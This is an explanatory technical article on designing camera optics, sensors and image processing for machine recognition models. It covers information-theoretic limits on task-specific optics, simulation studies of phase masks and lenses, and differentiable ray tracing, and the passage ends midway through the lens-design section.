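# Cameras designed for machine perception: co-designing optics, sensor and processing for a model instead of a human viewer

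## How a camera turns light into a model's input

A camera for machine perception has a lens, sensor and processing designed for a recognition model instead of a human viewer. Recognition models are neural networks that take an image and return a label for the whole picture, boxes around the cars, or a class for every pixel. Most images that cameras capture now go to algorithms, according to Zhu (2024) in *Imaging, Computing, and Human Perception*, but traditional processing still aims for pictures that look good to people. Co-design instead means choosing the camera hardware or processing together with the recognition model, and judging the result by how well the model performs its task.

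Zhu describes the camera as an encoder and the model as a decoder. Light from a street varies with position, direction, wavelength and time, and the camera reduces it to a grid of numbers. The model can only estimate whatever the camera discards, so it helps to look at what each stage of an ordinary camera discards, and for whose benefit.

In an example scene, a small patch of a street at dusk contains the edge of a pedestrian's dark sleeve against a grey wall. Using invented but plausible numbers, each sleeve pixel collects 100 photons during the exposure, each wall pixel collects 400, and a pixel is full at 5,000.

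### From the lens to the RAW image

An ideal lens would send all the light from one point of the sleeve to one point on the sensor. A real lens spreads it into a small patch, the point spread function (PSF). Klinghoffer, Somasundaram and colleagues (2022), in *Physics vs. Learned Priors*, write the measured image as

$$y = f(x * h + \eta)$$

where *x* is the scene, *h* the PSF, *η* the read noise and *f* the camera's response. The star stands for convolution: replace every scene point by a copy of the PSF and add up the copies. At the sleeve's edge, some of the wall's light therefore lands on sleeve pixels.

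Lens designers usually reduce this blur by minimising the RMS spot size, the root-mean-square distance of the light rays from the centre of the spot they form. That is a sensible target for sharp pictures, but it reduces the shape of the PSF to one number. Because the distances are squared, a tight bright core with a faint wide halo can have a larger RMS spot size than an even, medium-sized spot, even though the core keeps the sleeve's edge sharper. The lens and an ordinary sensor also lose the light's phase and polarisation, which people cannot see in a photograph.

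A pixel only measures how much light arrives, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a colour filter array (CFA), usually the 2×2 Bayer pattern of one red, two green and one blue filter. Bayer explained in the 1976 patent *Color imaging array* that human vision discerns detail in brightness better than detail in colour, so the elements that carry brightness (in practice the green ones) should be the most frequent. Each pixel records only one of the three colours, so two thirds of the values in the finished colour image are estimates. The filters also merge the spectrum into three broad bands, so two fabrics that differ only within a band are recorded as the same colour.

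The camera then sets exposure time and gain, the amplification of the signal. *JOCA* (Yan, Bryson and Dansereau, 2025) simulates pixel intensity as the product of exposure time, gain and photon arrival rate, cut off at the sensor's white level. Automatic exposure commonly aims for a pleasantly bright picture. *SEE* (2025), a paper on brightness adjustment, defines accurate exposure partly by a mean intensity between 0.4 and 0.7 of full scale, which it calls desirable for human observation. When a camera brightens a street at dusk to that level, a traffic light may exceed the white level by so much that the image no longer shows its colour.

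Noise enters at the same point. Photons arrive at random, and the variance of their count equals its mean, as *Der Standard EMVA 1288 zur Charakterisierung von Kameras und Bildsensoren*, a German account of the industry's camera-measurement standard, sets out. The sleeve's 100 photons thus fluctuate by about 10 and the wall's 400 by about 20. The electronics add read noise on top. Yan and colleagues combine the two as

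$$\sigma^2 = \frac{G}{G_0}\,\sigma_p^2\, I + \frac{G^2}{G_0^2}\,\sigma_r^2$$

where *I* is the intensity, *G* the gain, *G*₀ the gain at which they calibrated the camera, and *σ*ₚ and *σ*ᵣ the photon and read noise (they call the second one thermal noise). The formula shows why exposure and gain are not interchangeable. Doubling the exposure time doubles the sleeve's signal but raises its photon noise only by a factor of 1.4, so the signal-to-noise ratio climbs from 10 to about 14. The price is twice the motion blur if the pedestrian is walking. Doubling the gain doubles signal and noise alike: the picture looks brighter, and the sleeve stands out from the noise no better than before.

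Finally, the sensor rounds each reading to a whole number. With 12 bits, or 4,096 levels, one step in this example equals about 1.2 photons, well below the noise. With 8 bits, one step would equal about 20 photons, twice the noise on the sleeve. The result is the RAW image, which is roughly proportional to the light received. The EMVA 1288 standard specifies how to measure dark noise, gain and quantum efficiency (the share of photons that the sensor registers) up to this point. None of these quantities depends on how a picture looks.

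### The image signal processor

The image signal processor (ISP) turns the RAW image into a viewable one. The order of its steps varies somewhat between makers, but two papers that redesign the ISP for recognition, *FreqAdapt* (2026) and *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), list nearly the same steps.

Black-level correction comes first. A sensor in total darkness still reads some positive number, and the ISP subtracts it so that zero means no light. The ISP also replaces dead pixels with values from their neighbours, and neither step has much to do with what human viewers prefer.

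Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at every pixel. At a red pixel on the edge of the sleeve, a simple method estimates green by averaging the four green neighbours. If three lie on the sleeve, at 0.02 of full scale, and one lies on the wall, at 0.08, the estimate is 0.035 instead of the true 0.02, which gives the edge a false tint. Better algorithms detect edges before averaging, but their results are still estimates. Demosaicing exists mainly because a screen needs three colours at every point.

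Denoising involves a similar trade-off. Averaging nine sleeve pixels cuts the photon noise from 10 to about 3.3 but also blurs the weave of the cloth. Neural denoisers have this trade-off too. In *Task-based performance evaluation of deep neural network-based image denoising* (2021), making the networks deeper reduced the mean squared error but worsened the detection of signals in the images.

White balance multiplies the colour channels by separate gains so that a grey wall looks grey under an orange street lamp. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) describes this as simulating human colour constancy, our tendency to see a white shirt as white in any light. White balance removes evidence about the lamp. In the version given in *BurstGP* (2026), a paper on reconstructing images from RAW bursts, it also clips any value that the gains push above full scale. A 3×3 matrix then converts the sensor's colours to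 those of a standard display.

Gamma correction is the clearest example of a processing step designed for human viewers. The ISP raises each value to a power, 1/2.2 in *BurstGP*, before rounding to 8 bits. In a linear encoding, the sleeve would be at level 5 of 255 and the wall at level 20. After gamma correction, they are at about 43 and 81. The darkest hundredth of the brightness range now gets about 31 steps instead of two or three, and the brightest tenth gets about 12 instead of 25. This suits people, who notice small differences in shadows more readily than equal differences in highlights, but it leaves less precision for sunlit paint and bright sky. Many ISPs also apply a tone curve, which compresses a wide range of brightness into what a display can show while keeping contrast pleasing.

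Sharpening amplifies fine detail to offset blur from the lens and demosaicing, but too much of it leaves bright and dark halos along the sleeve. Compression, typically JPEG, then discards detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. It often stores colour at lower resolution than brightness, for the same reason Bayer gave for the filters.

Some of these losses are more serious than others. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) treats colour conversion and tone mapping in its baseline chain as invertible, and attributes most of the distortion to denoising and demosaicing, with JPEG adding more. A network could in principle undo an invertible step, but these steps are invertible only if no values have been clipped or rounded, and a real ISP does both. *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) goes further, arguing that the standard stages discard information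 and add artefacts that degrade machine performance. The comparisons of RAW, standard and task-tuned processing test which steps a model can do without.

### Picture quality and task performance

There are two ways to score all this. Picture quality compares the image with a clean reference or with human taste. Its workhorse is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

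Here *R* is the range of possible values and MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. On a scale of 0 to 255, an MSE of 100 gives about 28 dB. PSNR weights every pixel equally, so an error on the pedestrian counts no more than an equal error on the pavement. Other measures of picture quality assess sharpness, local structure (SSIM) or similarity as computed by a trained network (LPIPS).

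Task performance measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones. When the model gives each image one label, the measure is accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. In object detection, a predicted box counts as a hit if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of true objects found. Averaging precision over all levels of recall, and then over classes, gives mean average precision (mAP). Segmentation uses mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and truth agree on a class by the area that either covers, then averages the results over classes.

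Cameras can rank differently on picture quality and on model accuracy. *Task-Driven Lens Design* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) simulated several two-element lenses and fed the resulting images to the same classifier. The lens optimised for the classifier reached 70.08% accuracy with a PSNR of 19.46 dB, while the best of the lenses designed for low blur reached 68.54% with 23.65 dB. The second lens's higher PSNR means that its images were much closer to the originals, even though the classifier was less accurate with them. This does not always happen. Among the three-element lenses in the same experiment, the one optimised for the classifier had the highest accuracy and the highest PSNR, though not the smallest spot size.

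A picture-quality score is a better guide to model performance when an image is degraded evenly than when the damage is uneven. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, degraded 10,000 photographs in 250 ways each and recorded the responses of 75 vision models. The rank correlation between PSNR and their machine-based quality score was only 0.24 for classification and 0.32 for detection, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For LPIPS, it was 0.53 for detection. *Data Quality Matters* (2025) reports a much closer link between LPIPS and performance, 0.74 for detection and 0.87 for segmentation. The location of the damage may explain part of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the LPIPS correlation for detection was 0.73 when the whole image was degraded evenly and 0.40 when the damage was mainly in the background.

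### Choosing the camera for the task

Co-design replaces the first yardstick with the second. In general form, its objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\phi(g_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\Theta$$

The camera *g*, with parameters *θ*, turns the scene *x* into an image. The network *f*, with weights *φ*, turns the image into an answer, and *L* measures how far that answer is from the right one, *y*. The expectation averages over the scenes the system will encounter. *Θ* is the set of cameras that somebody could build within limits on size, cost, power and manufacturing.

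Joint optimisation trains *θ* and *φ* at the same time. If the camera simulator is differentiable, the task error yields a gradient for the curvature of a lens just as it does for a network weight, so gradient descent can update both together. Some choices are discrete, however, such as which sensor to pick from a catalogue. Yan and colleagues handle these with a genetic algorithm, which creates new camera designs from the ones that scored best, while gradient descent trains the network. Yan and Dansereau (2026), in *Differentiable Task-Driven Coded Aperture Camera Design with 3D Gaussian Scene Representations*, argue that such searches, like those based on reinforcement learning, become inefficient as the number of parameters grows. They instead use a smooth approximation to the choice among 43 commercial sensors, which keeps the gradient usable and still selects a real sensor.

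Frozen-network design optimises only *θ* and keeps the trained network fixed. Yang and colleagues argue for it because a lens has tens of parameters while a network has millions or billions, training both together is often unstable, and retraining a large model is expensive. Freezing the network also makes results easier to interpret, since any gain must come from the camera. Under joint optimisation, some of the gain may come from the network adapting to the new images, so a fair comparison needs an ordinary camera whose network has been retrained in the same way.

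A frozen network is vulnerable to covariate shift, a change in the inputs a model receives while the right answers stay the same. If designers swap the lens or switch off the gamma curve, the image still shows the same pedestrian, but its pixel values are unlike those in the training set. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that learned methods for medical images assume new data will resemble the training data and may fail when it does not. Similarly, a network trained on finished sRGB photographs, the standard format for screens, may do badly on RAW images because they are unfamiliar, even if they contain more information. Designing a camera around a frozen network can therefore favour designs similar to the cameras that took its training pictures.

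### Where the idea came from

The oldest precursor of co-design is computational imaging, in which engineers design the hardware and the reconstruction algorithm together. X-ray astronomers could not focus X-rays with ordinary lenses, so they put a patterned mask in front of the detector and computed the image afterwards. Klinghoffer and colleagues trace later coded apertures for depth and high dynamic range back to this technique.

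The idea of scoring images by task came from medical imaging. In *Objective assessment of image quality* (1990), Barrett measured image quality by performance at estimation and classification. Barrett, Myers and colleagues (2015), in *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose*, argue that an image's quality can be rigorously defined only by its medical purpose, whether the "observer" is a radiologist, an algorithm or a mathematical ideal. Task performance matters for human viewers too. Delfino and colleagues describe a CT study in which three readers rated AI-reconstructed scans higher for quality than conventional ones (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5) but found fewer liver lesions in them (136 of 161, against 159). The AI scans also used a lower radiation dose, so the study doesn't show whether the reconstruction or the dose made the lesions harder to find.

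Differentiable camera models combined these two lines of work. In 2018 Sitzmann and colleagues optimised a lens surface and a reconstruction algorithm by gradient descent, then manufactured the lens. Tseng and colleagues later put a multi-element lens, the ISP and the recognition network into one trainable chain. Most such work simulates a camera's effect on existing flat photographs, which cannot show what a wider field of view would have captured. Yan and Dansereau avoid this limitation by rendering from three-dimensional scenes reconstructed from real photographs. *Beyond Bayer* (2026) disputes, on grounds of information limits, that shaping the PSF can help dense prediction (tasks with an answer for every pixel).

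Several kinds of evidence help show whether co-design works. Proofs limit what any camera could gain, under assumptions that may not hold on real streets. Researchers can easily try many designs using simulations and processing comparisons, but errors in the simulated optics or noise affect the results. Capturing images with physical cameras avoids this problem for the devices and scenes tested, and building the hardware also lets researchers measure its energy and data use. Tests on unfamiliar cameras show how well a gain generalizes, and researchers use attack experiments to look for failures that an average score would hide. Product documents and crash investigations cover systems in use, but they seldom isolate how much the camera contributed to a success or failure.

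## What proofs say a task-specific camera can gain

To prove anything about cameras in general, one needs a yardstick that does not depend on a particular network. The usual choice is mutual information, which measures how much a sensor's readings reveal about the right answer. Write *C* for the right answer, such as "tank" or "no tank", and *Y* for the readings. Then

$$I(C;Y) = H(C) - H(C\,|\,Y)$$

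where *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the readings, and *H*(*C*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Both are in bits. If a tank is present half the time, *H*(*C*) is one bit, so even the most detailed picture of the scene holds at most one bit about the tank. Ashok, Baheti and Neifeld (2007), in *Task-Specific Information*, gave this quantity its name and computed it for detecting a tank and for telling a tank from a jeep. The grass, the shrubs and the position of the vehicle all take up room in the image, but none of them counts towards the total. Neifeld, Ashok and Baheti (2007), in *Task-specific information for imaging system analysis*, added the task of locating the target.

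The data-processing inequality makes this a useful measure for camera design. If a computer produces *Z* from *Y* without new data from the scene, then *I*(*C*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*C*;*Y*), because anything one can infer from *Z*, one can also infer from *Y* by computing *Z* first. So no denoiser, demosaicing algorithm or larger network can recover task information that the measurement lacks. A denoiser may still help a particular network, because the inequality limits the best possible use of the data, and real networks do not extract everything in their input.

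Fano's inequality turns bits into errors. With *K* possible answers, the error rate of any decoder satisfies

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(C) - I(C;Y) - 1}{\log_2 K}$$

For ten equally likely classes, the entropy *H*(*C*) is 3.32 bits. If a camera delivers only one bit about the class, any network that processes its output must therefore have an error rate of at least 40%.

### When the sensor reads every pixel

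Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Optimization of Incoherent Imaging for Classification Under Detector-Limited Readout*, asked whether a phase mask can raise *I*(*C*;*Y*) above what ordinary sharp imaging gives. A phase mask is a thin transparent element that delays light by different amounts across its surface, and so shapes the PSF. The masks they consider are passive, meaning that they add no light. The light is incoherent, like daylight, so light from different scene points simply adds up in brightness. Their model is

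$$Y = AX + \epsilon$$

where *X* is the ideal image, *A* the blur that the mask causes, and *ε* Gaussian noise that the detector adds afterwards, independently and with the same variance *σ*² at every pixel. Their theorem states that, with every pixel read,

$$I(C;\,AX+\epsilon) \le I(C;\,X+\epsilon)$$

The proof first shows that a blur cannot increase an image's overall size, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A blurred image is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the original. The weights are never negative, and they add up to at most 1 because the mask creates no light. Each shifted copy has the same overall size as the original, so the weighted sum cannot be larger than the original. In symbols, this is ‖*A*‖₂ ≤ 1.

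The next step splits the noise into two independent parts:

$$\epsilon \overset{d}{=} A\eta + \zeta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \zeta\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\sigma^2(I-AA^{\top})\big)$$

The symbol over the equals sign means "has the same distribution as". The covariances of the two parts, *σ*²*AA*ᵀ and *σ*²(*I* − *AA*ᵀ), add up to *σ*²*I*, the covariance of the original noise. The split works only if *ζ* has no negative variance in any direction, which the bound on *A* guarantees. For example, if the mask passes stripes of a certain width at half their contrast, the blurred noise *Aη* supplies a quarter of the noise variance at that width, and *ζ* supplies the other three quarters.

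Substituting the split into the model gives

$$AX+\epsilon \overset{d}{=} A(X+\eta)+\zeta$$

The right-hand side describes blurring an ideal camera's noisy image and adding more noise, which anyone could do on a computer. The result is statistically identical to what the masked camera records. The masked camera's readings are therefore a degraded version of the ideal camera's, and the data-processing inequality completes the proof.

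This argument makes no assumption about what the scenes look like, and *C* can be a digit, a list of boxes or a class for every pixel. Because the ideal camera can imitate the masked one, its best attainable accuracy is at least as high, as is its mutual information. The argument also works if photon noise is the only noise, because a blur then has the same effect as sending each photon to a randomly chosen nearby pixel, and a computer could reshuffle the ideal camera's photon counts in the same way. A sensor with both photon noise and read noise needs a further argument.

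Ideal imaging is the condition that matters more in practice, and no real lens quite achieves it. Wang and colleagues approximated it with a simulated diffraction-limited lens, and found that training a mask jointly with the classifier brought no gain over that lens at full readout. A cheap lens with visible aberrations falls further short of the ideal, so a better-designed lens could improve on it without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also assumes an optimal decoder. A fixed network may perform better with one kind of blur than with another, even if the first preserves less information. Either an imperfect lens or a suboptimal decoder could reconcile the theorem with the classifier-optimised lenses of Yang and colleagues.

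### What a blur costs at each spatial frequency

*Beyond Bayer*, by Khan and Gauch, reaches a related conclusion through spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of stripe patterns, with broad stripes at low frequencies and fine stripes at high ones. A PSF *p* passes stripes of frequency *ω* at some fraction |*p̂*(*ω*)| of their contrast. Since a PSF is never negative and sums to 1, this fraction cannot exceed 1, and only a PSF that is a single sharp point passes every frequency in full. If the scene *x* and the noise are Gaussian, with the same statistics everywhere in the frame, the information rate is

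$$I(y;x)=\frac12\int \log\!\left(1+\frac{|\hat p(\omega)|^2\,S_x(\omega)}{S_n(\omega)}\right)d\omega$$

where *S*ₓ and *S*ₙ are the power of the scene and of the noise at each frequency. Take a frequency where the scene has 15 times the power of the noise. An ideal lens collects ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits there. A lens that halves the contrast cuts the power ratio to 3.75 and collects 1.12 bits. Sharpening the image afterwards restores the contrast, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor. Without noise, software could undo the blur exactly, except at frequencies that the lens had removed altogether.

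The formula shows how much information is lost at each frequency, which the theorem of Wang and colleagues does not. But it measures information about the whole scene, whereas a segmentation network needs information about the labels *s*. Khan and Gauch connect the two with the chain *I*(*ŝ*;*s*) ≤ *I*(*y*;*s*) ≤ *I*(*y*;*x*), where *ŝ* is the network's prediction, and conclude that optimising the PSF can at best match a sharp lens in dense prediction. That conclusion does not follow from the chain, because lowering *I*(*y*;*x*) need not lower *I*(*y*;*s*). The theorem of Wang and colleagues supplies the missing step, since its *C* can be a complete map of labels.

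It also limits the explanation that *Beyond Bayer* offers for gains in classification. Khan and Gauch argue that a single label needs only a summary of the scene, so a structured PSF can discard detail without harm and may even act as a useful "optical prior". With full readout and an optimal decoder, the blur cannot make single-label classification more accurate, though it may do no harm.

Neither proof covers the colour mosaic, which leaves two colour values unmeasured at each pixel and so strictly violates the theorem's assumption of full readout. Khan and Gauch include the mosaic in their simulated camera but leave it out of their proposition about the PSF. They argue the opposite for the filters, because a filter determines which mixture of colours a pixel measures, and a mixture that separates road from pavement could carry more task information than one chosen for human brightness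 vision. Their argument is limited by their simulated scenes, which have only three colour channels, so at most three filters can be independent and any others repeat mixtures the sensor already has.

### Total information and useful information

Laura Waller's group at Berkeley has made information about the whole scene into a practical design tool. Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2024), in *Information-driven design of imaging systems*, estimate it from ordinary captures, using

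$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\,|\,X)$$

They fit a probabilistic model to a set of noisy images, which gives an upper bound on *H*(*Y*), and then subtract the entropy that comes from the noise alone. This requires no reconstruction network or ground truth. It is also a better yardstick than resolution, as a simple example shows. Suppose the object is either one point of light or two close points of half the brightness, with equal odds. An optimal classifier always tells them apart if the image carries one bit of information about which object is present, and can only guess if it carries none. A blurrier image with little noise can carry more of that information than a sharper image with a lot of noise.

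The design method IDEAL adjusts a camera by gradient steps to increase the estimated information in its measurements. In simulations of colour filters, radio telescope layouts and lensless cameras (which have a patterned mask in place of a lens), measurements with more estimated information gave more accurate reconstructions of pictures.

The total information in a measurement was a poor guide to classification accuracy. In a ten-class test with lensless cameras, a measurement of 32 × 32 pixels held about 307 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes at most 3.32 bits. Nearly all of the measured information concerned differences between objects of the same class. Designs with similar totals differed in accuracy, although each design did better with less noise. In a test on white blood cells, lighting the cells with a single LED gave more information than its accuracy at predicting protein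 levels would suggest, partly because this lighting also picks up imperfections in the microscope, which the estimator counts as information.

*Computationally Efficient Information-Driven Optical Design with Interchanging Optimization* (2025), which presents a version of IDEAL that needs less computation, warns that maximising total information may favour busy regions that are irrelevant to the task, and suggests class-aware versions of the measure. On a street, for example, the camera could end up optimised to record foliage. An older measure, task-specific information, avoids this problem by definition, but computing it requires a model of how each class produces its images.

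For ordinary scenes, maximising total information leads back to a sharp lens. In *Designing lensless imaging systems to maximize information capture*, Kabuli, Pinkard and colleagues (2025) started with 25 randomly placed small lenses and optimised their positions, widths and weights to capture a scene larger than the sensor. The design converged to one lens for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, four for scattered beads and eight for handwritten digits. Their explanation is that overlapping copies of a crowded scene become hard to tell apart, while copies of a sparse scene fill parts of the sensor that would otherwise record nothing. In physical captures of photographs shown on a monitor, an ordinary lens captured the most information, followed by an array of small lenses and then a diffuser.

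The bead and digit results are consistent with the theorem because part of each scene falls beyond the edge of the sensor, and a sharp lens loses that part completely. Similarly, a sensor that skips pixels loses parts of the scene inside the frame.

### One pixel and a spot that may miss it

In a simple example, a spot of light is either present (class 1) or absent (class 0), with equal probability. If present, it has brightness 4 and is equally likely to be at any of four positions. The sensor has one pixel per position but reads only one of them. The optics can either form an ideal image or spread the spot's light evenly over all four pixels. The noise is Gaussian, and the decoder is optimal.

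When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the pixel behind the sharp lens reads about 4 in a quarter of the scenes with a spot and about 0 in all other scenes. The best decoder answers "present" when the reading exceeds 2. It gets nearly every absent case right but only a quarter of the present ones, for an accuracy of ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 62.5%. With the blur, the pixel reads about 1 whenever the spot is present, wherever it lies. A threshold of 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean reading of either class, so the decoder is right 99.4% of the time.

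With noise of standard deviation 2, the blurred classes lie only a quarter of a standard deviation from the threshold, and accuracy falls to 59.9%. The sharp lens gives 58.5%. Reading all four pixels changes the order:

| Noise | One pixel, sharp | One pixel, blurred | Four pixels, sharp | Four pixels, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 99.4% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 59.9% | at least 75% | 69% |

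For the blurred image with four pixels, the best decoder adds the readings, which gives a total of 4 or 0 with noise of 4. For the sharp image, even a simple rule (answer "present" if any pixel reads above 3.1) is right 75% of the time. This illustrates the theorem that blur can only reduce accuracy when the sensor reads every pixel.

The blur helps so much with one pixel because it removes the variance caused by the spot's movement. The average reading in class 1 is 1 with either lens, but with the sharp lens the reading jumps between 0 and 4 as the spot moves. This adds a variance of 3 that has nothing to do with whether the spot is there. The blur cannot remove the detector's noise, whose variance is 0.04 in the first case and 4 in the second. As the noise grows further, the blur's advantage shrinks towards zero but never reverses. If the task were to locate the spot, the single blurred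 reading would hold no information about its position.

### Separating the classes

Wang and colleagues generalise this reasoning with a measure called squared Mahalanobis separability:

$$d^2=\Delta\mu_Y^{\top}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1}\,\Delta\mu_Y$$

Here Δ*μ* is the difference between the two classes' average readings, and *Σ* is the covariance of the readings within a class, including noise. With a single reading, *d* is the number of standard deviations between the class averages. The blurred one-pixel camera above has *d*² = (1/0.2)² = 25 at low noise and (1/2)² = 0.25 at high noise. For two equally likely Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the best possible accuracy depends only on *d*, and Wang and colleagues prove that *I*(*C*;*Y*) always rises with *d*².

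They then ask how the optics change *d*² when the sensor takes only one reading for every *k* positions along a line. Sampling this coarsely causes aliasing: fine stripes become indistinguishable from broad ones, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Each frequency *m* in the readings then mixes *k* frequencies of the original image, *ℓ*₀ to *ℓ*ₖ₋₁, and contributes

$$\hat d^2[m]=\frac{\Big|\sum_{r}\hat q_r[m]\,\hat H[\ell_r]\,\Delta\hat\mu[\ell_r]\Big|^2}{\sum_{r}|\hat q_r[m]|^2\,|\hat H[\ell_r]|^2\,\hat S[\ell_r]+k^2\sigma^2}$$

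where *Ĥ* is the fraction that the optics transmit, *q̂* the weight from the readout pattern, Δ*μ̂* the difference between the class averages, and *Ŝ* the power of the variation within a class.

With *k* = 1, every position gets its own reading. Raising the transmission |*Ĥ*| then never lowers the result, so a sharp lens is best, consistent with the theorem. With *k* = 2, blocking a frequency can improve the result. For example, a low frequency might have a class difference of 2 and within-class power of 1, while the high frequency that folds onto it has no class difference and within-class power of 9. With readout weights of 1 and no noise, a sharp lens gives 4/(1 + 9) = 0.4, and optics that block the high frequency give 4/1 = 4. Adding a noise term of 40 changes these results to 4/50 = 0.08 and 4/41 ≈ 0.098, which reduces the advantage from a factor of 10 to about 1.2.

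Co-designed optics therefore offer a large gain in this model only when the sensor skips or merges pixels, the noise is low, and the difference between classes lies at lower spatial frequencies than the variation within each class. If the classes differ in the fine stripes, a mask that removes the stripes also removes the information needed to tell the classes apart.

### Tests on synthetic images, digits, clothing and house numbers

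Wang and colleagues tested these predictions in simulation. In the basic test, two classes differed by a faint two-lobed pattern, with an amplitude of about 0.011 on a background of 0.6, partly hidden by random texture at higher frequencies. They trained a mask with 30 adjustable shape coefficients together with a linear classifier on 20,000 images, and compared the mask with a fixed, focused lens.

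The image was a grid of 256 × 256 points, divided into 16 × 16 blocks with one reading per block. Each reading summed a central square of side *s*. At *s* = 1, the sensor read 256 of 65,536 points, or 0.4%, and at *s* = 16 the readings covered every point. Without noise, the mask's advantage was largest at *s* = 1, because the focused lens captured only the parts of the image that landed on the read points, while the mask redirected the useful part onto them. As *s* grew, the focused lens caught up.

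A different test summed whole blocks and varied the number of readings from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32. The mask did better than the lens at every resolution. Its advantage was clearest at intermediate resolutions, because both lost too much information at the coarsest settings and there was little room for improvement at the finest. The pattern was the same with four classes instead of two.

One variation added noise with a standard deviation of 2%, 5% or 10% of the average brightness at each point. More noise shrank the advantage, especially at small *s*, so the largest gap moved to intermediate squares. Another variation kept the strength of the class difference fixed but shifted it to finer detail. The mask still helped at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, it helped with small and medium squares, but both systems got worse as the squares grew, because summing neighbouring points averages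 away the fine detail that separates the classes.

The standard datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The researchers enlarged each image to 1,024 × 1,024 points but took only 4 × 4 readings, so the classifier had to work from 16 numbers. They varied the central squares from 1 to 256 points on a side and repeated each setting with five random seeds.

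| Dataset | Where the classes differ and vary | Effect of the trained mask |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Class differences at low frequencies, much of the within-class variation higher up | Clear gain |
| FashionMNIST | Class differences at low frequencies, with substantial variation there too | Gain |
| SVHN | Strong within-class variation in the same low band as the class differences | Smaller gain |

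This order matches what the separability analysis predicts, even though the classifiers were deep networks and the images were not Gaussian. However, there were only three datasets, and they differ in more than their frequencies. SVHN also had a different network from the other two. The gains depend heavily on how few readings the sensor takes. With 8 × 8 readings on MNIST (64 numbers instead of 16), the gap between mask and lens became small. The authors expect smaller gains on natural images whenever the answer depends on edges and textures.

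The choice of baseline also matters, because the trained masks worked largely by suppressing fine detail, and an ordinary lens slightly out of focus does that too. Comparing the mask only with a lens in perfect focus doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from defocusing alone.

### Fewer readings, each with more light

In earlier work on task-specific information, Neifeld and colleagues found that "projective" imagers can beat conventional ones when the signal is weak. This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose masks lose their advantage as noise rises.

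A projective imager measures weighted sums over the whole scene instead of individual pixels. In the simulation by Ashok and colleagues, a tank could appear at 64 positions in a scene of 80 × 80 pixels with six kinds of clutter. An ideal conventional imager needed a signal-to-noise parameter of 34 to obtain 0.9 of the one available bit, and optical blur raised this to 43. A projective imager that took 24 sums needed a value of only 18, with no more light.

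The difference arises because the conventional imager spreads its light over 6,400 pixels, each of which adds noise, while the projective imager gathers the same light into 24 readings and so adds noise only 24 times. Measuring too many sums brings the noise problem back, because each sum then receives less light. A phase mask of the kind Wang and colleagues studied cannot gather light this way, because it blurs every scene point identically. As Pinkard and colleagues put it, such optics can disperse light but not concentrate it again. Weighted sums can bring light from all over the scene to one detector, so they need not satisfy the condition ‖*A*‖₂ ≤ 1, and the full-readout theorem does not apply to them.

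The possible gain is large if the designer knows what to look for. Ashok, Baheti and Neifeld (2008), in *Compressive imaging system design using task-specific information*, optimised the choice of sums and the share of light each one received. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, their best simulated design obtained 0.9841 bits of information about whether the target was present, against 0.0979 for the conventional imager. Target detection suits this approach well because, in the 2007 model, the designer knows the tank's exact appearance in advance, and only its position and the clutter vary.

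## What simulated design finds for lenses and colour filters

The proofs compare every camera with an ideally sharp one, but a cheap lens with two or three plastic elements always leaves some blur. Its designer has to choose which kind. Most research on task-driven optics studies that choice in simulation. A program models a lens, blurs ordinary photographs the way the lens would, and measures a network's accuracy on the blurred images.

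### From light rays to a gradient

In *Image Quality Is Not All You Want*, the first version of their *Task-Driven Lens Design*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2023) simulated small plastic lenses in front of a sensor with a 4 mm diagonal. They described each lens surface by its position, its curvature and a few coefficients for its departure from a perfect sphere, and used differentiable ray tracing to adjust these numbers in small steps.

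Each step starts with a distant point of light. The program traces 256 rays from it through the lens, bending them at every surface according to Snell's law, which gives a ray's new direction from its incoming angle and the refractive indices on either side of the surface. It does this for nine directions, from the centre of the view to the edge, at three wavelengths each, or about 7,000 rays in total. The points where the rays reach the sensor form the point spread function (PSF).

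Simply counting the rays in each pixel would not work, because a ray that shifts by a hundredth of a pixel usually stays in the same pixel and leaves the count unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each ray among the four nearest pixels:

$$\text{PSF}(p)=\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{|p_x-x_i|}{L}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{|p_y-y_i|}{L}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\max(1-t,\,0)$$

Here (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is the point where ray *i* lands, *p* is the centre of a pixel and *L* is the pixel's width. A ray that lands 0.3 pixel widths to the right of a pixel's centre and 0.2 above it gives that pixel 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of its energy. If a change in curvature moves the ray another 0.1 pixel widths to the right, the share drops to 0.48. The program can therefore compute how every pixel of the PSF changes when any surface changes slightly.

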